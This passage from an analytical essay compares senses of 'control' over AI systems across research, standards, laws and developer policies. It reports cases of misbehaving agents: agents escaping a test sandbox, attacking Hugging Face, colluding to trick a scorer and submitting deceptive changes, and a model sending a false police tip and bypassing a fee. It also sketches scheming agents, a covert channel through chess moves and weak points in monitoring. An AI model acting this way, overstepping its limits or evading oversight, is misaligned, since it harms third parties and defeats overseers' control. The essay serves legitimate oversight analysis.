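The objection does show that developers learn little about the quality of a system's work from a successful control evaluation. A developer may be confident that a model can't escape or seize the company's computers, and still have no idea whether the model's proposed method for making the next model safe is any good.

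In the same discussion, another reader worried that developers would use these techniques to build more dangerous AI sooner. If developers can get valuable work out of systems they don't trust, they have less reason to wait until they can trust them. Shlegeris answered that this worry applies to anything that gives AI developers more options, and he did not claim that it was wrong. The worry deserves more weight when control is a condition of deployment, because meeting the condition also gives a developer permission to deploy.

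### One model, one set of permissions, one set of safeguards

A finding of adversarial control applies only to a specific model with specific permissions and safeguards. It states that the model has less than a given chance of causing specific outcomes, even if it tries to cause them. A change to any of these can make the finding false.

An update might let the invoice agent find a flaw in the bank's software that the previous version would have missed. If the company lets the agent add suppliers to the approved list, the list no longer limits where the money can go. If the accountant starts checking every thirtieth day instead of every fifth, the most the agent can lose rises from £100,000 to £600,000. Redwood Research wants developers to repeat the analysis after every important change, as security teams do. Its examples include training a new model, launching a new service and the mere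 passage of time.

A finding usually carries over to a system that can do strictly less, but not to one that can do more. Taking away one of the agent's permissions, for example, doesn't give it any new way to cause harm.

Running more copies can also invalidate a finding. Suppose one agent has a 0.1% chance each year of getting past its safeguards. If a company runs 1,000 of these agents and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, and they might cooperate, so a test of a single agent could be a poor guide to how a thousand would behave.

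### Why control weakens as models improve

Greenblatt and Shlegeris don't expect control to work for arbitrarily capable AI. Control relies on people, and on weaker AI models they have reason to trust, to check what the strongest system does. As the gap in ability grows, these checkers understand less of what they are checking. The evaluations also become less reliable, because testers can't play an opponent whose abilities they can neither match nor estimate. Greenblatt and Shlegeris worry most about hacking, persuasion and the manipulation of scientific results.

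They hope developers will build AI that can greatly reduce later risks before building AI that nobody can control. They say this belief is hard to justify briefly and comes mostly from thinking through many cases. They also acknowledge that a developer moving as fast as possible might get from the first kind of AI to the second in less than a year. Anthropic says one limitation of its own assessment is that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. A developer might therefore not notice when its old findings stop being useful.

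Their essay treated GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as plainly too weak to scheme, and therefore as one that could help check stronger models. The best models at the end of 2026 are far more capable, so developers who want a stronger checker than GPT-4 need another reason to trust it.

Another advantage that Greenblatt and Shlegeris counted on has been shrinking. The models of 2024 could do little extended reasoning without writing it out in words that people and programs could read. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that some of the most useful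 monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops, and that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

Monitoring can also be incomplete for more ordinary reasons. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found gaps in the system that OpenAI was using in July to watch its own agents.

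As models' reasoning becomes less readable, Anthropic's interpretability team is trying to compensate by monitoring models' internal activity directly. Lindsey writes that the decline makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitoring. The techniques still need that work, so a developer can't yet assume that they will replace readable reasoning.

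## Human oversight and loss of control in AI standards, laws and company policies

A developer with gaps in its monitoring may still have to show that a system is under control before releasing it, depending on which laws apply and what the company has promised. Most texts that impose or propose such duties either require that people be able to intervene in a system or deal with loss of control. Very few set a level of control that a system must reach before release.

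### Observable states and transfers of control

In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its sister body for electrical standards, published the technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in the system's functioning. The system must be able to show its state to the controller, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

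These two conditions resemble Kalman's observability and controllability but are much weaker. The controller doesn't need to know the system's whole state or be able to move it into every other state, so a system with a status light and an off switch could qualify. A "state" here is a stage of operation. ISO/IEC recommends that each state last long enough to test, be observable by qualified people, and have a defined means of entry. The invoice agent's "running" and "suspended" states would meet these recommendations, but a state the company would very much want to detect, such as "planning to defraud the company", would not.

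In a *transfer of control*, one controller gives up the switches and other points where it can act on the system, and another takes them over. The transfer doesn't change what the system is doing. If the clerk gives up the suspend button on Friday and a colleague takes it over on Monday, the agent keeps paying invoices all weekend and nobody can stop it. The specification also covers the *cost of control*, which includes time, energy and side effects. Suspending the agent delays payments to honest suppliers, and a clerk who has caused one false alarm may hesitate to press the button again.

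A system is "out of control" in this vocabulary if it is in an unsafe state and "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions", for instance because a connection has failed. This definition fits a system that has broken down better than one that disobeys. An agent that could obey an order to stop but ignores it would at least fail the second condition for controllability, but an agent that obeys every order until it has a good opportunity to disobey would meet that condition. The specification includes ways of testing controllability, but it is voluntary and doesn't prevent anyone from releasing a system that fails the tests.

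### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a similar ability in *high-risk* systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and safety components of products such as medical devices. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it during use. They must be able to understand its limitations, monitor it, override its output and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically.

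Article 14 of the EU AI Act restricts release. Before putting a system on the market, the provider must identify the oversight measures and either build them in or specify what the deployer should do. For most of the uses the Act lists, however, the provider assesses its own compliance.

Control in Article 14 is close to operator controllability, but without the percentages that separate the classes in ISO 26262. The article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". A provider could supply a clear screen, a stop button and a training course without measuring how many errors the overseers catch. A court might one day decide that the word "effectively" in the article requires more.

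The rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, is stricter. The deployer can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing and border control. If each person wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4%. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake.

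None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to cover most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending regulation published in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore release a hiring system for private employers in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without meeting Article 14. Article 14 probably doesn't cover the invoice agent at all, because paying suppliers is not a listed use.

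### How often overseers catch errors

A person with a stop button can prevent harm only after noticing that something is wrong. Several studies from 2026 found that people who supervise AI agents often fail to notice.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of human oversight. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do programming work with Claude Code, an agent that asks for permission before it runs commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. An automated checker called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

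Anthropic published these figures to support switching its customers to auto mode, and the testers had none of their own projects at risk. But even if people caught four times as many dangerous commands when their own files were at risk, they would still approve nearly half of them. Having the testers review commands alongside auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 that auto mode let through.

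In ordinary use, customers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same customers reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to individual steps. They may also reject plans as a matter of taste, which would be little evidence of whether they would spot a dangerous one.

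Errors are harder to catch when the work looks correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks an AI agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden error. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants readily found the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

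Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After seeing their results from the first three tasks, participants improved from 28% to 51%, so feedback may be useful, although they had also had more practice. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A visible failure may have made them alert only briefly, but these counts are too small to rely on.

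A better display may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user and tested their designs in three studies of 12 people each. In the first study, with the original display, people and agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. With the final design, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by citing the reasonable-looking process that had led to it.

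Oversight is difficult partly because the overseer usually has another job. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains, the same person is trying to finish a task and judge the safety of every step towards it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effects clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a program that inferred its user's preferences from past approvals could get them wrong.

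On the other side, Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic measurements in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble, which would be a sensible use of limited attention. More frequent interruptions do not show that users interrupt at the right moments, however. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based partly on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, distinguishes monitoring and steering an agent from auditing its work afterwards. It also notes that small mistakes can spread quickly because agents act fast and across many systems.

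Most of these people were writing software, and a professional whose only job is to supervise a medical system might do better. But the studies give no reason to assume this, so the provider would have to show it by planting errors and checking whether the supervisor catches them.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, the principle from the weapons debate. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the *tracing* condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to watch the system or be able to stop it.

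Suppose a weapon stops its attack when the soldiers it is approaching surrender, because its commander would regard surrender as a reason to stop. This weapon satisfies tracking better than a missile that a person fires and cannot recall, even if that person chose the target. In Roff and Moyes's example, an operator presses "fire" whenever a computer gives the cue. This operator does not help satisfy tracing, because the operator doesn't understand what the weapon is about to do.

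Tracing could be a workable condition of deployment. An inspector can interview a named person and check that they have the necessary training and authority. Tracking is much harder to check because it is close to alignment.

In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. A UN conference in Geneva discussed autonomous weapons the same month. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States and Russia prevented a mandate for a treaty. The conference therefore didn't make meaningful human control a legal condition for using a weapon.

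### Four definitions of loss of control

In 2025, a coding agent wiped a company's live database after its user told it not to change anything. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use this case to show how much definitions of loss of control differ.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models helps developers comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. The Code's definition of loss of control covers cases where people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Taken literally, this includes the wiped database, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. Stix and colleagues think the drafters meant something more serious, since the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. Developers who sign the Code commit to releasing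 a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report reserves "loss of control" for systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", and the 2026 edition keeps the idea. The database case doesn't qualify, because regaining control was simple. A model that a criminal had stolen and was running wouldn't qualify, because the criminal would control it, even though the developer had lost it as completely as Dr Franck lost his car. The report advises governments and cannot restrict a release.

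California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the state. Loss of control of a model, which the law doesn't define, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the wiped database, which injured nobody, would not count as one. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts if it does so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and, by the time they deploy a new model, a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks, but they don't need an official's approval to deploy it.

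The broadest definition is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in 2025. It includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". The wiped database clearly qualifies. Read literally, the definition also covers a chatbot that writes 600 words when its user asked for 500. The bill would forbid developers to deploy advanced systems unless they took part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. This would make testing a condition of deployment, without requiring any particular result. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

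### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

Stix and colleagues tried to bring some order to this by collecting the scenarios that researchers actually worry about. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. They then proposed three grades:

- *Deviation* causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, which they adapted from a threshold that the US government used for national-level events.
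- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and affects all of humanity. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

The wiped database is a deviation, which in their view shouldn't count as loss of control. The grades would help a legislator who wants a rule that covers disasters but not chatbots that merely disobey instructions.

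Stix and colleagues describe two dimensions, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop), but they use the same estimate of economic cost for both. Their scale therefore in effect ranks events by cost, which makes it less informative than it looks. An agent that copied itself onto thousands of computers and could not be removed would count as a deviation as long as it did little damage. An accident that cost $2 billion before somebody stopped it would be above the threshold for bounded loss of control. The first event is probably more worrying for anyone deciding whether to release the next model. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and that some deviations may be early warnings.

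A grade also describes an outcome, which nobody knows before release. Since researchers don't agree on which abilities would let a model escape control, Stix and colleagues recommend restricting where the model is used, what it can access and what it has permission to do. This advice avoids the problem because the restrictions are a form of constraint enforcement, which an inspector can check in advance.

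### What the developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published a policy on releasing dangerous models. Under all four policies, the company itself decides whether a model is ready to release.

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or hold back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of development. The company now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, and separately lists the stronger measures it thinks the whole industry should take.

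The argument has some force, because one company's pause doesn't make its rivals' models safer. But the same argument could justify dropping almost any costly safeguard, and a commitment that depends on what rivals do gives the least protection when competition is fiercest. Anthropic may still delay a release because of a bad finding in a risk report, but its policy no longer makes a pause automatic.

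The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. To show that it has addressed the risk of misalignment, OpenAI can argue that the model is aligned, that it cannot act independently, or that monitoring and restrictions would stop it. Only the last argument relies on adversarial control. A group of internal advisers reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

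The OpenAI agents escaped during a test in July 2026, so a condition that applied only to public release would not have stopped them.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deals more directly with models that resist control. It includes warning levels for models that can reason well enough to "undermine human control" if the company takes no further precautions. At the first level, it proposes automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning, though this has since become less dependable in some leading models. When a model reaches a critical level of a dangerous ability, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model externally and, in some cases, before using it widely inside the company.

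Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to hold back a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one. Both promises concern misuse by people. The framework's 2026 successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, adds loss of control.

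SB 53 gives such promises some legal force in California, which can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its published framework. However, the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons, so it can limit what it could be fined for by promising less.

### "Safely and controllably"

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, proposes a much stricter condition. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would apply before anyone had a system to deploy, and would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

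The statement lists "safely" and "controllably" separately, so evidence that a superintelligence would be harmless would apparently not be enough if nobody could control it. But it doesn't specify who should have control, over which outcomes or how reliably. A right of control would be far too weak a condition, since a company has that right over any model it owns. State controllability would offer little reassurance if anybody could steer the system, and a human operator could hardly react in time to a system that thinks much faster than people. Constraint enforcement and adversarial control best fit the concerns in the statement, because these include human extinction. Greenblatt and Shlegeris don't expect adversarial control to work for arbitrarily capable AI, so the ban might never end if the statement requires that kind of control.

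The statement also doesn't specify who would control the system, which matters just as much. Many of the signatories would be alarmed by a superintelligence that reliably obeyed one government, even though that government could control it. The requirement of public support may be meant to address this, but one country's public could support a system that everyone else feared.

Engineers assess the design of a nuclear reactor before anyone builds it, and researchers can learn a good deal from weaker AI systems. This partly answers an objection that opponents of the ban could raise, that scientists can't reach a consensus about a system nobody has built. If such research still isn't enough to predict whether people could control a superintelligence, supporters of the ban would take this as a reason to wait. The vague wording also made it easier for people with very different politics to sign.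 That is reasonable for a public appeal, but a law would have to be more specific.

### The texts compared

| Text | Sense of control | Evidence required before release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Ability to observe a system and intervene | None, as the specification is voluntary | The organisation that adopts it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Operator controllability, without a pass mark | Oversight measures in the design or in instructions to the deployer | Usually the provider, under regulators' supervision |
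| Meaningful human control | Response to human reasons, and a responsible person | None, as the Geneva conference produced no treaty mandate | Governments, if they agree on rules |
| EU Code of Practice | Ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | An assessment that systemic risks are acceptable | The developer, under the EU AI Office's supervision |
| International AI Safety Report | Control by anyone at all | None | Nobody, as the report is advisory |
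| California's SB 53 | Undefined | A published framework and a summary of risk assessments | The developer |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Obedience to instructions, rules and intended goals | Participation in government testing | The developer, once it has complied |
| Anthropic's policy | Alignment and adversarial control | Risk assessment, with no automatic pause | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's framework | Alignment, limited ability or adversarial control | Sufficient safeguards at the "High" level | OpenAI's leaders |
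| Google DeepMind's framework | Mainly adversarial control, through monitoring | A safety case at critical levels | Google DeepMind |
| Meta's frameworks | Prevention of misuse, with loss of control added in 2026 | Risk assessment, and reduction of high risks | Meta |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Unspecified | Scientific consensus and public support, before development | Unspecified |

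## Cases in which the senses of control disagree

A company can meet one of these requirements for control and fail another with the same AI system. For a large company with an invoice agent, the difference could be nearly $10 million in one day.

### Twenty thousand payments a day

Suppose the company has grown and its agent now makes 20,000 payments a day. A clerk reviews 200 of them, and the other 19,800 go out unreviewed. The 200 include every payment above $500, because the bank won't release more than that without the clerk's approval.

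In tests, the agent sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account. That averages two errors a day, which cost at most about $1,000. But a misaligned agent could misdirect all 19,800 unreviewed payments in one day. At $500 each, the company would lose $9.9 million. Random errors would take about 27 years to cost that much. The agent could also keep to one error in 10,000 until the day it acted, so testing would not reveal the risk.

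The five specialists who inspect the agent would reach different conclusions. The lawyer would find that the company has a right of control and keeps it even while money is leaving its account. The functional-safety assessor would reject the arrangement, because a clerk who sees 1% of payments can catch only about 1% of random errors, and even the class "normally controllable" requires at least 90%.

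The system-safety engineer might well approve the agent. If the company can tolerate a loss of $5,000 a day, it can tolerate ten errors, and at the tested rate it would see more than ten in a day about once in 330 years. The engineer's guarantee is sound as long as ten errors is a fair limit on the disturbance. The AI safety researcher would answer that the agent is able to make 19,800 errors. The control theorist would ask whether inputs can move the agent into any state. Nobody has shown that they can, and proof would not reassure the company, since a stranger might find the input that triggers the theft.

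Now suppose the bank stops releasing unreviewed payments once they add up to $50,000 in a day. This limits losses from both errors and theft, so the engineer and the AI safety researcher can both accept it if the company can afford to lose $50,000. It works against a scheming agent only if the agent can't change the limit. If somebody has given the agent an administrator's login to save time, random errors will rarely change the limit, but a scheming agent would raise it first.

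The ceiling would also delay payments to suppliers. All 19,800 payments would fit under it only if they averaged about $2.53 or less. If the typical payment is $100, the bank will stop after 500 payments and the remaining suppliers will have to wait. The company could instead apply the ceiling only to accounts it has never paid before. The agent could then still overpay existing suppliers, but the company would know whom to ask for the money back.

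Choosing the reviewed payments at random would help too, because the $9.9 million figure holds only if the agent knows which payments the clerk will see. If every payment on a given day is below $500, the clerk picks 200 at random, and the bank releases nothing until the clerk has finished, then an agent that misdirects 69 payments, worth less than $34,500 in total, has an even chance that at least one is in the sample. If the clerk overlooks half the frauds in the sample, the agent can misdirect 138 payments at the same risk of being caught.

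None of these measures stops the agent from paying a small invoice twice. If the company has prohibited double payments, it lacks constraint enforcement for that prohibition, even though the ceiling gives it adversarial control over large losses.

### Stolen weights

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a leading AI model and runs them on private computers, and the model does whatever the thief asks. In the thief's hands, the model has complete state controllability. It also has operator controllability, because the thief can switch it off if it malfunctions during a task. The people the thief uses it to attack have neither kind of control over it.

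The developer still has the right to decide how the stolen copy may be used but cannot enforce that decision. A French court might say that custody had passed to the thief, as it did with Dr Franck's car. Unlike Franck, the developer still has the original on its own servers, and may control it in every sense while controlling the identical stolen copy only in the legal sense.

Operator controllability is a poor guide here because it concerns malfunctions, and an obedient model that helps a criminal isn't malfunctioning. Adversarial control fails because the developer's safeguards were not stolen along with the weights. Even an excellent evaluation of those safeguards would not apply to the stolen copy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude 4 You*, quotes Anthropic's description of two separate standards that it applied to its model Claude Opus 4, one to make the weights harder to steal and the other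 to limit misuse of the deployed model. The separation makes sense because safeguards on the deployed model do not make up for a failure to protect the weights.

### An agent too fast to stop

Imagine an agent that balances a national power grid by making 1,000 decisions a second. It is well behaved, and when a power station fails, it keeps the grid within safe limits. The company that runs the grid has the right to direct it. The company's engineers can put it into any operating mode within ten minutes by sending new settings.

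That is enough for state controllability, which has no deadline, but operator controllability is practically zero because the agent makes 600,000 decisions in those ten minutes. A distracted driver needs about 0.7 seconds to start steering and ten seconds to take in the road again. An engineer who reacted as quickly would be 700 decisions behind when they first moved and 10,000 behind when they understood the situation.

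The grid is under control in the sense of constraint enforcement, with the agent as the controller. But nothing except its own good behaviour would keep the agent itself within limits, so the agent is under neither constraint enforcement nor adversarial control.

Like Wood's thermostat, the agent routinely works all day without anybody stepping in. But the worst a thermostat can do is make an office uncomfortable, and its owner can predict what it will do.

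The company could add a second program that is fast enough to intervene. Anthropic has built one for its own tests. It blocks an attempt to escape from the test environment before the action runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. Such a program could provide constraint enforcement without any operator controllability, because the person is alerted only after the program has acted. But it can block only what it detects, and ending the task is not safe when the task is keeping the power on. The AI's good behaviour therefore still matters a great deal. In its September 2026 assessment of earlier security incidents, Anthropic wrote that secure infrastructure will only ever be one of several layers of protection, and that Claude should behave appropriately when the others fail.

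### A chess player that nobody can steer

A very capable AI system with unknown aims runs on a sealed computer. Its only output is its next move in a game of chess, and a simple program blocks illegal moves. The system ignores all requests, and nobody has found a way to make it play one legal move rather than another. Two companies both claim to own it, and a court has ordered them to leave it alone until their lawsuit ends.

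The system has no state controllability, and for now nobody has a right of control over it. It is out of control on Dennett's definition, but it is safer than the invoice agent, the stolen model or the agent on the power grid. The blocking program enforces the limits on its output, and a player who dislikes the game can walk away, so the system has trivial operator controllability. If the seal holds, it is also under adversarial control, because it can affect only the result of a chess game.

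Even this narrow output can carry a message. In a position with 30 legal moves, choosing a move conveys about 5 bits of information, so 40 such moves could encode about 24 characters, enough for a password. That would matter only if the system knew a secret and somebody outside knew the code. Letting the system answer medical questions in plain language would make it much more useful but also give it many more ways to influence people.

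### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, from a test environment that was meant to be isolated from the internet. California is suing OpenAI over this incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, the tests measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws, and the company had disabled certain safeguards to see the models' full ability. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity.

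OpenAI had several warnings. In May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the security tests, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop. Agents then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The tests resumed on 7 July.

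Agents were on the internet again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible and stopped the tests.

OpenAI had a right of control the whole time, since it ran the models, set their tasks and could have ended the tests on any of those days. Operator controllability failed, because the order to stop came a week after the break-in ended. Stopping seems to have been fairly easy once somebody decided to do it, so a better stop button would not have helped much.

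Constraint enforcement failed as well. The agents were supposed to stay off the internet, but the repairs in early July closed one way out and left open another that OpenAI didn't know about. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Leveson would call this a faulty process model, because the leaders were controlling the test runs separately while the agents were working as a group.

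Some of the evidence on adversarial control comes from an outside investigation by Greenblatt and two investigators from METR, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat in the test, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The safeguards therefore failed against agents that mostly wanted a good score, and would probably have done no better against agents that wanted to cause harm.

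OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That may be right, but those guardrails were not in use here. Nobody appears to have measured state controllability. Being able to shut a model down shows only that one state, off, is reachable.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using message boards since May and were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigation also did not cover how effective the safeguards were, so the explanation of why they failed comes from OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

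The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI to read the records. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quote a footnote about an agent that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description. The summarising model's account did not make clear that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive. This casts some doubt on the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because a model that interprets the records leniently would miss such behaviour. The investigators could not question the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

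### Claude on real websites

The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were much less serious. Claude models had acted on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, in ways nobody at the company intended. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found so far as minimal.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police a false tip about a person seen in the area. It sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and the police heard about it on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

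Anthropic had the right to direct the model throughout, but operator controllability failed because for 72 days nobody there knew that anything needed correcting. The tip did little harm because the police department's system marked it as spam. The police didn't explain why, and Anthropic had no influence over that filter.

It is less obvious whether the model broke a limit. Its instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. A false murder tip is arguably destructive. The more important mistake was that nobody had written the necessary rule, and Leveson's ferry passengers were stranded for much the same reason. An instruction is also a weak way to enforce a limit, because it works only if the model follows it.

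Constraint enforcement failed more clearly in another case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 worked around a state agency's required fee and queried its database without paying.

An instruction not to submit any forms would probably have prevented the false tip, but nobody gave one. The incident is therefore compatible with high state controllability, which Anthropic's account doesn't measure.

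If Anthropic is right that the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, the tip did not really test adversarial control. Adversarial control would probably have failed such a test, because a hostile model with the same access could have sent many false tips in 72 days. The harm was small because of what the model happened to do and how the police filtered it, and Anthropic could not have counted on either.

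Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This counts as constraint enforcement because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The company has also built tools that blocked all the described cases when it tested them. That result is weaker evidence because the tools' builders already knew what to look for.

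Nobody knows how many similar actions remain undiscovered. Anthropic withheld some details to protect the organisations involved, and says further analysis may change its view of these cases. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, who welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### Every case against every sense

None of the five senses implies any of the others, because for any two of them, in either order, the table contains a case that has the first without the second. Adversarial control comes closest to implying constraint enforcement. A case has adversarial control without constraint enforcement only when a company sets a limit on something less serious than unacceptable harm, such as double payments.

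| Case | State controllability | Constraint enforcement | Operator controllability | Right of control | Adversarial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent without a daily ceiling | Not shown | Yes, for up to ten errors a day | No | Yes | No |
| Invoice agent with a ceiling it cannot change | Not shown | Yes for the daily total, no for double payments | No | Yes | Yes, if a loss of $50,000 a day is acceptable |
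| Stolen weights, with the thief as controller | Yes | No | Yes, for malfunctions | No | No |
| Stolen weights, with the developer as controller | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fast agent on the power grid | Yes | Yes for the grid, no for the agent | No | Yes | No |
| Sealed chess player | No | Yes | Yes | No, until the lawsuit ends | Yes, if the seal holds |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Not measured | No | No | Yes | No, with the safeguards in use |
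| Claude on real websites, reported October 2026 | Not measured | No | No | Yes | Not tested, probably no |

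## Which sense could be a condition of deployment

If control is a condition of deployment, somebody has to decide whether a system has it before anything has gone wrong. A usable condition meets four criteria:

1. An inspector can test for it before release.
2. It covers the serious ways in which the system could cause harm.
3. The finding stays valid as the model, its users and its permissions change, or lapses when it stops being true.
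4. It names who has to meet it.

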